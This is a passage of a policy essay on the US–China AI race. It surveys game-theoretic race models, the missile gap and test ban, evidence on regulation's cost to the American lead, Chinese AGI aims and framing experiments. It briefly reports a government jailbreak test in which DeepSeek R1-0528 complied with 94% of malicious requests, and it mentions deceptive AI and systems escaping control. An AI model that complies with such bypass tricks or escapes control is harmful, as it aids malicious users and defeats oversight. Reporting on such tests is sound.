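Much of this work began with the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and none has the option to stop. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

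A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose under three assumptions about what the teams know. The next table applies their formulas to two teams, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. In this case, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

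| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Knowing about capabilities generally makes a disaster more likely. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows that slightly less caution would secure the win, while an ignorant team takes the extra risk without knowing whether it needs to. At the lower enmity, however, two teams that know everything about each other are safer than two that know only about themselves. More competitors usually increase the danger too. At full enmity, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

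When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity. At full enmity (a value of 1), a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues did not study false reports, but under the same rule, a leader that wrongly came to believe its lead was only 0.1 would cut its safety level to 0.1. Race talk could therefore reduce safety by making the rival seem closer or by raising enmity. The model can't be used to test whether such talk would start a race, because every team in it is racing from the beginning.

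### Models with a way out

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The result depends on C, the cost of a catastrophe compared with a safe win, which is worth 1. Their formulas give these results for two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence can be built:

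| If the winner takes | States can only race | Both racing and both pausing are stable | States pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 70% of the advantage | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

A government that puts C at 1.2 sees no alternative to racing if it thinks the winner takes everything. If it thinks the loser keeps some of the benefits, it would pause as long as it trusted its rival to pause. Believing "winner takes all", which is a claim about payoffs, can therefore change which game officials think they are in.

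The thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on expert surveys that they admit are very uncertain, and their paper is a preprint. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but their evidence includes the Biden order that Trump had already revoked.

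Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh address trust more directly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Continuing risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm would stop if the other did, but each suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. This suspicion closely resembles the claim that China would never accept limits.

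Suppose news of a rival's stopping takes two units of time to arrive on average. With the numbers that Fudenberg and Koh use for illustration, the result depends on how likely a firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop:

- Below about 9%, both firms always race until disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race forever.
- Above about 17%, stopping first can pay, and the highest possible chance that two willing firms race forever falls as trust rises.

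Those percentages are low because, in the example, continuing almost certainly leads to ruin, so a small amount of trust is enough.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help firms agree to stop. At a trust level of about 8%, both firms can agree to stop when news is slow. When news is somewhat faster, the agreement fails because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. When news is very fast, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the rival will quickly follow. The result in *Racing to the Precipice* differs partly because teams there learn that a rival is close behind, which encourages them to cut corners, whereas a firm here can stop once it learns that its rival has.

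Firms can slow down and speed up again in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than the fastest possible AI development, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology moves ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. There are three ranges of risk:

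- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep to a safe pace permanently.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium but unconditional racing does not.

The lower cutoff is the growth in profits that a firm gives up when both firms slow down, and the upper cutoff is the growth it gives up when it slows down alone. The gap between them depends on β, so beliefs about the rival matter over a wider range of risks when each firm's progress does more harm to the other.

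In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two evenly matched firms would each get 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both paced, and 0.345 if both raced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing, so it races even though both firms would be better off pacing. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. They wrote the model for firms that care only about profit, but think it might apply to the United States and China.

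*To regulate or not* (2019) described an AI race as a series of rounds in which safe development is slower and costs more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in an idealised race in the laboratory. Participants responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. The result suggests that hearing "we are falling behind" could lead people to cut corners. But the participants were responding to their actual position in the game, and experiments that change only a game's name test the effect of words more directly. The result also does not prove that AI is an assurance game, since people copy their opponents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas too.

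### What the models take as given

These models can't show which game the United States and China are playing, because the modellers choose the payoffs. Changing an assumption can also reverse a result. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that if the danger continued after every firm had stopped, greater danger could prolong the race, because the firms would have less to lose.

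Most of the models treat a government as a single person with one set of interests, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections can reward decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. A choice between racing and pausing also leaves out most of the laws that legislatures consider. A government can still choose modest rules when it trusts its rival too little to choose strict ones. In the opening example, if a modest reporting duty left a lone regulator with 1.5 instead of the 0 it gets under strict regulation, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

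The models show what follows when trust is low, but their largest omission is speech, because nobody in them says anything that lowers trust. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes one way that trust falls. His spiral model works like the loop that Arbel and Tokson describe for AI, and it explains why each side misreads the other. A state that arms to protect itself knows that its own intentions are peaceful and assumes that everyone else knows this too, so when its neighbour arms in response, it sees aggression. Each round lowers p on both sides.

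Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive and sees restraint as weakness. Neither model fits every rival, and a policy that is sensible under one can be disastrous under the other. People who warn that race talk is self-fulfilling assume a spiral, while hawks assume an aggressor that needs deterring, so the two groups could agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about China.

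Alexander Wendt went further in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), arguing that states learn to be enemies or friends from how they treat each other, and that the lack of a world government does not by itself make them enemies. As he later put it, Americans find 500 British nuclear weapons less threatening than five North Korean ones. On this view, whether a lone racer gets 3 or 5 depends on the relationship between the states as well as on the technology. But Wendt also thought that hostile relationships are hard to change once established, so officials couldn't end one just by describing it differently.

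*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) applies similar ideas to the AI race. AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the world's top Go player in China in May 2017, two months before China's State Council published its AI plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". American writers took up the comparison and soon described an AI cold war. Boine thinks American efforts to contain China then probably encouraged it to race. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the order of events and includes no Chinese records showing why officials acted.

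### The missile gap and the test ban

Historians can check the race claim that followed Sputnik. After the satellite's launch in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the United States was well ahead.

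Kennedy had already accelerated American missile programmes, and his administration settled on a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built up its own force and by about 1970 had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He called the pattern an "action-reaction phenomenon".

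That looks like Jervis's spiral, and a false claim very probably helped start it. But much of the American build-up came after analysts knew the gap was false, so the mistake cannot explain all of it. The Air Force had given some of the highest estimates of Soviet strength and wanted more missiles of its own. Khrushchev also had reasons to build, especially after his retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The episode supports the view that claims about a race can create one, but also that interests keep races going.

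The Partial Test Ban Treaty is evidence that rivals in a race can accept binding limits. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their mistrust was well founded, since the Soviet Union had ended an informal pause in testing two years earlier. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A conditional promise like this makes sense in an assurance game, where each side wants to stop if the other does.

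The treaty also had a domestic benefit, because radioactive fallout was reaching children's milk. It constrained the military relatively little, since both superpowers could continue testing underground, and did. The negotiators had left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. So the treaty did not end the arms race, and a sceptic can fairly say that it restricted only what was easy to give up and easy to monitor. Governments could detect an atmospheric explosion from far outside the country that set it off, but an AI company can develop a system internally for months before outsiders know what it can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

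## Whether regulation would cost the lead: evidence on the premise

If the United States cannot adopt binding AI regulation without losing its lead, then describing AI development as a race does not hide any option the country actually has. Whether regulation would lose the lead depends on facts about AI models, the cost of rules and China's intentions.

### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves from roughly human level to superintelligence. Whoever controlled them would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

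Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very fast. He also thinks nuclear weapons wouldn't protect the side that was behind, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable them.

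He thinks China could catch up by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. He doesn't expect a treaty to hold, since either side could secretly break it, and a short head start could be enough to win. In his view, safety therefore depends on the size of the lead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems and still lead, but a country two months ahead would fall four months behind.

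Aschenbrenner argues for having a lead and being willing to give up some of it. He worries that a less cautious China, free of "unreasonable regulation and delay", could take the lead, but his most urgent demand is that AI companies accept much tighter security, which is itself a burden. He also has a financial stake in his thesis. Transformer reports that his hedge fund manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and thinks research on deceptive AI behaviour weakens its case for optimism about safety.

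Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears a race between the US and China. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. *2028* (2026), an Anthropic policy paper, adds that a close contest could make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic asks the US government to close loopholes in chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models and promote American AI abroad. It doesn't ask for lighter safety rules. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*, Amodei wants transparency rules alongside chip controls, and by September 2026 he was calling for the industry to coordinate its pace.

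The Trump administration draws the opposite conclusion about rules. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports that the president posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in September 2026 and told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology. Arbel and Tokson report that Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins".

Yet some of the administration's AI advisers don't expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology. If AI is mainly a contest for customers, there is more room to regulate than Aschenbrenner's argument implies, because a company can win back lost customers.

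### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri thinks any American lead is too brief to justify giving up safety rules. He relies on Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The American lead shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. China closed most of the gap with about a tenth of America's AI computing power and $9.3 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States.

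He attributes this mostly to falling costs and the spread of knowledge. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 but $450,000 in 2022. Researchers move between companies and countries, and about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models released in 2023 were open, so others could download and adapt them.

Gaps in test scores can understate a lead, because two models that both score near full marks may still differ widely on harder problems. A lag measured in months is more informative. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That lag is shorter partly because some of the leading open models,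 such as Meta's Llama, were American.

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that American systems were "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones, while admitting that such estimates are uncertain. It also reported that Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models closed. If that continues, the gap between open and closed models will become a less reliable measure of the gap between the two countries.

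The lead has survived, but it is short. Anthropic thinks the United States could extend it to between 12 and 24 months by denying China chips. It cites a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and training their own models on the outputs of American ones, which is called "distilling". The smuggling, at least, is well documented, and federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

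Abiri doubts that chip controls can preserve a lead. He cites DeepSeek's success with restricted chips and a study of 30 semiconductor firms that found no harm to their innovation. But chip firms' research spending is weak evidence of whether Chinese AI developers have enough chips, and executives at leading Chinese laboratories have named a chip shortage as a chief constraint. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from such controls. If Anthropic is right, chip controls would do much more to extend a lead than repealing safety rules would.

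Slowing American developers might also slow Chinese ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, because Chinese companies depend so much on distilling American models. But if American companies paused, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing models until they had nearly caught up. The United States could therefore lose most of its lead without China getting far ahead.

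None of these measurements refutes Aschenbrenner. Abiri thinks a lead of months is worth little, while Aschenbrenner thinks months could decide everything once AI starts to improve itself. They disagree about how fast AI will advance at that point, and the size of past gaps can't settle that.

### How much rules slow developers

Most of Abiri's evidence that regulation can coexist with innovation comes from other industries. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation, and he credits California's zero-emission mandate with helping to create Tesla. In Britain, the financial regulator's "sandbox" let chosen firms test new products under supervision, and those firms raised 15% more funding. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process.

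Some of this evidence is weak. A sandbox is a service to the firms it admits, so it shows little about how much a safety duty would burden them. Abiri also presents a survey about digital assets as "AI-specific". In that survey, 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main spur to growth. His figure for faster data clearance comes from IBM's description of its own voluntary programme.

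The drug example supports the hawks in one respect. Well-resourced regulators can work much faster, but 9.9 months is still longer than Epoch's average for the American lead, so a licence that took as long as a drug approval could use up the whole lead.

Compliance costs can be large. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. He also accepts that the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is costly for smaller firms. But he follows the law professor Anu Bradford in blaming Europe's technology gap mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

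Economists have found heavier costs than that summary suggests:

- Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that the law drove about a third of available apps from Google's app store. The arrival of new apps fell by half.
- Mert Demirer and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), used records from a cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. European firms cut the data they stored by 26%, as if the law had made data 20% more expensive.

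Estimates for AI law are less reliable. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers whose figures it had used objected that the think tank had applied their upper estimate of extra costs to AI spending in general, when they had meant it for companies that build "high-risk" systems and have no quality controls in place.

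The GDPR studies also do not transfer easily to frontier AI. Privacy law applies to almost any firm that holds personal data, including app makers with two employees, whereas most proposals for regulating frontier AI would apply to a handful of very rich companies. If new safety duties cost the American industry $1 billion a year, that would be less than 1% of private investment in American AI in 2024. An expense of that size is unlikely to determine who leads, but having to wait months for permission might.

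The most direct evidence on how long regulation delays companies comes from China, which already has binding rules for generative AI. Regulators there held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a security assessment. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once companies knew what paperwork to submit. The length of the delay evidently depends on how well officials run the assessment. The assessment also delays a model's release rather than its development, because engineers can build the next model while they wait.

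### Whether speed makes a country safer

Abiri considers security over three periods, taken from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. In the near term, he worries about cyberattacks and disinformation, such as the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly sent share prices down in May 2023. Labels that record where an image came from would help, but he thinks companies won't adopt them widely unless the law requires it. In the medium term, AI could help more people make biological weapons, so he wants developers to test models before release and suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In the long term, a developer might build an AGI system that nobody could control or recall.

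His own evidence on the spread of AI complicates this argument. If Chinese developers can match American models within months, American rules can't keep a dangerous ability out of the world for long. Anthropic cites a US government test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 in which testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models, so someone whom an American chatbot refuses to help can try a Chinese one.

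Even a few months' lead can be valuable, however, if defenders use it well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, only to selected partners. Firefox's makers used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This is good evidence for the hawks' claim that being first matters. But the benefit also depended on restricting the release, which a law could require every developer to do.

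Developing AI quickly also carries a risk when rivals use American models. Business Standard describes an Anthropic report from September 2026 on people in China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere who had used its Claude models for hacking, surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also reported five cases of use that could have supported biological weapons development. Leading the field doesn't protect a country much if its adversaries can use the leading model, and a developer that rushes has less time to prevent misuse.

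Abiri overstates the benefits of restraint when he claims that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to countries that complied and constrained those that didn't. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Abiri argues more convincingly, and Aschenbrenner agrees, that a rival doesn't need to win the race to build a model if it can steal the finished one.

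### What China's government is trying to build

The argument for a race to AGI assumes that China is also racing. When Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2024, he thought China had yet to join, and wrote of what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". Two years later, observers still disagree about whether it has.

Transformer reports the evidence sceptics give for doubting that China is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for using AI across its economy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state programme to build AGI would probably require. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through the economy over decades and did not guarantee victory for whoever had them first. Chinese researchers are also less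 united behind the idea that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and several prominent ones think AI must first learn to act in the physical world.

Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it the next month. Translators usually render the term as AGI, though it can also mean the less dramatic "general-purpose AI". The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses similar language, promising to "explore development paths" for it. Abiri quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen, who wrote in the party's newspaper that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

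Chinese AI companies' budgets are very small relative to their ambitions. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. However, low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and capital rather than a lack of interest, and Anthropic points out that the Chinese state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Chinese policymaking is also secretive, so a military AGI programme could exist even though a published economic plan doesn't mention AGI.

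On balance, the public record fits a Chinese government that wants leading AI for its economy and army and is keeping AGI open as a possibility, not one running a national crash programme to build it. That weakens the claim that any American delay would hand China superintelligence. It matters less to the argument about shorter-term military and cyber threats, because the Chinese army already buys commercial models and could use better ones whatever the Politburo thinks about AGI.

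### Where the harm is domestic

*AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026) addresses the claim that America shouldn't regulate AI unless China does too. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, breaks the claim into three beliefs: that regulation stifles innovation, that the United States would therefore fall behind, and that China would cause the harm anyway.

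His reply begins with air pollution. Americans don't have to wait for China before suing a factory that fills their homes with smoke, because the harm is local and the remedy works whatever China does. The same is true of the Clean Air Act if its benefits to Americans exceed its costs to them.

Climate change is a harder case, because most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to other countries. Sunstein still thinks acting alone is often justified, because it reduces some of the damage to Americans and cuts other pollutants that kill people nearby. It may also encourage other countries to act, though he admits this claim needs more support than he gives it.

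AI companies are already subject to laws on fraud, libel and trespass, and it would be odd to suspend those until China adopted similar ones. Sunstein would let a new commission build on these laws, for example to protect property and cybersecurity, much as the Federal Trade Commission built on older law. He says the commission must address serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests. A rule against AI cyberattacks would not meet these conditions if it also held back the AI that defends against such attacks.

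The argument works well for harms that an American rule can prevent, such as an American company's chatbot defrauding its customers, but less well for a pathogen designed with a foreign model or a Chinese system that escapes control. Matt Reardon, commenting on Sunstein's article, objected that the current debate is mostly about rules strong enough to protect people from existential risk. Those rules would restrict the same research that might decide who wins. Sunstein recognises the problem in his third condition but doesn't solve it, because people disagree about which rules would endanger American interests.

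### Which rules competition makes costly

The evidence on leads, delays and domestic harm supports different conclusions about different rules. The entries in this table are judgments, because nobody has measured most of these effects directly.

| Rule | What it would delay | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for fraud and other domestic harm | Little, if courts are predictable | Small |
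| Reporting accidents and test results | Very little | Negligible |
| Security standards for laboratories | Some research, as staff lose easy access to models | Could lengthen it by preventing theft |
| Safety tests before release | Sales, by weeks or months | Small for military uses, larger for market share |
| A licence before training | Development, for as long as the regulator takes | Could use up a lead of several months |
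| A cap on capability or pace | Development, for as long as the cap lasts | Could end it unless China slows down too |

The claim that "we can't regulate because of China" is mostly wrong for the rules in the first three rows. Someone who fully believes in the race has more reason than anyone to make security standards compulsory. Pre-release tests cause little delay if the regulator is fast and a lot if it is slow, which is a reason to fund the regulator properly and set deadlines.

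The constraint is most likely to be real in the case of a cap. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers create a 4% chance of catastrophe each year and Chinese developers a 1% chance. A cap that halved the American risk would cut it by two percentage points, and would make the United States safer overall if it raised the danger from China, including the danger of a Chinese military advantage, by less than that. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fears would expect a far larger increase, while someone who thinks China is mainly interested in factories and hospitals would expect a smaller one. As in the game between two states, the domestic benefit can outweigh the effect of the rival's behaviour, but here nobody knows the size of either.

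Even Aschenbrenner's strategy needs some binding limit. He wants the United States to be able to stop AI development for six months at a critical moment, but several American companies are competing at the frontier, and one that stopped alone would lose ground to the others. Someone would have to make them all stop together. He proposes that the government take over the leading laboratories, which would interfere with them far more than a licence would.

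## Experiments on how the race argument changes opinion

A safety rule that would do the United States little harm can still fail if voters and legislators believe it would give China the lead. Researchers can test whether the race argument produces that belief. In an ideal experiment, they would give everyone the same facts about AI, describe its development to a randomly chosen half as a race, and ask everyone which laws they want and which they think could work. Because the halves were chosen at random, any difference between their answers too large to be chance would be the effect of the race description.

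Experiments that test how people's views on AI law change when only the description of AI development as a race is varied are hard to find, if any exist. Some of the closest experiments vary only the wording but are on other topics, and others are about AI but vary more than the wording.

### Games with different names

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had a few dozen Stanford students play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They told some students that it was the "Community Game" and others that it was the "Wall Street Game", but kept the rules and payoffs the same. In the first round, about two-thirds of players cooperated in the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game.

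Dormitory staff had picked the students they thought most and least likely to cooperate. Their picks did not predict who cooperated, and they expected the name to matter much less than it did. The same thing happened with Israeli trainee pilots and their instructors.

The word "community" might have this effect by making people want to be kind, or by making them expect kindness from the other player. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested these explanations in *Social framing effects* (2012), using the names "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game". When both players chose at the same time, the community name again produced more cooperation. But the difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move before responding, and when only one player controlled her own choice. If the name had made people kinder, it should have increased cooperation in those versions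 too. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that names change what people believe about each other rather than what they want.

Beliefs about the other player shouldn't affect a purely selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma. They matter in laboratory experiments because many people are willing to cooperate if they think the other person will, which makes the game an assurance game for them.

If governments behave like these players, race talk should do the most damage when neither side can see what the other is doing. Good inspections would then both make an agreement enforceable and leave less room for the label to influence each side's guess about the other. However, the name was nearly the only clue these students had about their partner. American and Chinese officials have decades of experience with each other, which should make any single word matter less. But they have also been hearing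 about the AI race since 2017, far longer than the one short session in which the students heard the name.

### When a rival has the weapon

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports two survey experiments on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Earlier polls, which asked about the weapons without any context, had found that most Americans opposed them. In the experiments, people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons were significantly more willing for the United States to develop them. People were also much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

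Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a Gallup poll. In general, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when people supposed that another country was developing them. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the National Security Commission on AI.

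So mentioning a rival can change what people want. But Horowitz varied the facts people were given, not just how they were described. Learning that an enemy is building a weapon gives people a new reason to want one, so his result fits the explanation that the constraint is real at least as well as it fits a framing effect. To separate the two, a researcher could tell everyone that China is developing the weapons and tell only half of them that this is a race.

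People's views on AI weapons are also a poor guide to their views on regulation. A person can want the army to have autonomous drones because China has them and still want chatbot companies to test their products. The race argument against regulation persuades people only if they think they have to choose between keeping up with China and regulating AI companies.

### An experiment in which everyone read about an arms race

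In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about something close to that choice, randomly assigning each person to one of four groups. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes the experiment. The report is from GovAI, a research centre that was then part of Oxford University.

All four groups first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning". The text also said that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. Every group except the control group then read a short news article.

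| Group | What the article argued | Whom it quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No article | Nobody |
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Stephen Hawking, on using AI for the good of all people |

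Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint work between laboratories or common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages.

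On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other to the same degree, so one answer was almost no help in predicting the other. Most people with hawkish views on military AI were evidently not opposed to cooperation. The correlation may hide some real conflict between the two views, though, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which pushes the correlation upwards.

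Of the three articles, only the one quoting Musk had a clear effect. It lowered support for military investment by 27%, according to GovAI, but it's unclear what this is a percentage of. The part of GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* on the experiment lists correlations and the share of people who answered "don't know", but not the size of any article's effect.

The size of the effect depends on what the 27% means. Suppose agreement was measured from −2 to 2 and the control group averaged 0.40, an invented figure for weak agreement. A 27% drop would lower the average by about a tenth of a point, to 0.29. If the average instead fell by 0.27 points and someone wrote this as a percentage, the effect was two and a half times as large. A fall of 27 percentage points in the share of people agreeing would be larger still, and very surprising after one short article. A fall of 0.27 points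 seems the most likely reading, since GovAI reports other differences in points on a scale, but nothing in the appendix confirms it.

Another reason for caution is that the article quoting Hawking gave the same warning about war but had little effect. Musk may have been more persuasive, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have distracted people from the danger. The result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one apparent effect about a quarter of the time. Elsewhere in the same appendix, GovAI set a stricter threshold when it ran ten or more tests.

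GovAI also thought that people who read the Musk article were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. The correlation was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the control group. Only a little over 400 people in each group answered both questions, so each figure has a margin of error of nearly 0.1, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The nationalist article is the closest to the way officials now talk, and it barely changed anyone's answers. But the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so this result isn't good evidence that race talk is weak. The experiment could measure only the effect of what the nationalist article added, which was advice about what to do in the race.

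Zhang and Dafoe's result suggests that telling people about a race doesn't necessarily make them want to win it. Support for military investment fell when people read, after the same opening, that the race could end in war. But neither statement mentions domestic law, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether Americans would accept binding duties on their own companies.

### Acting while others hold back

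Researchers have tested support for rules that other countries lack more thoroughly in climate policy than in AI. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied opinion in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on other countries doing the same. People preferred to respond to polluting countries with economic sanctions or public criticism, especially when the polluter was breaking a treaty.

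Thomas Bernauer has run similar experiments. In 2015, he and Robert Gampfer found that support for acting alone on climate change was fairly robust in India and the United States. He and Liam Beiser-McGrath then used samples in the United States and China to test what happens when other countries break their promises. They published their conclusion in 2019 as *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*.

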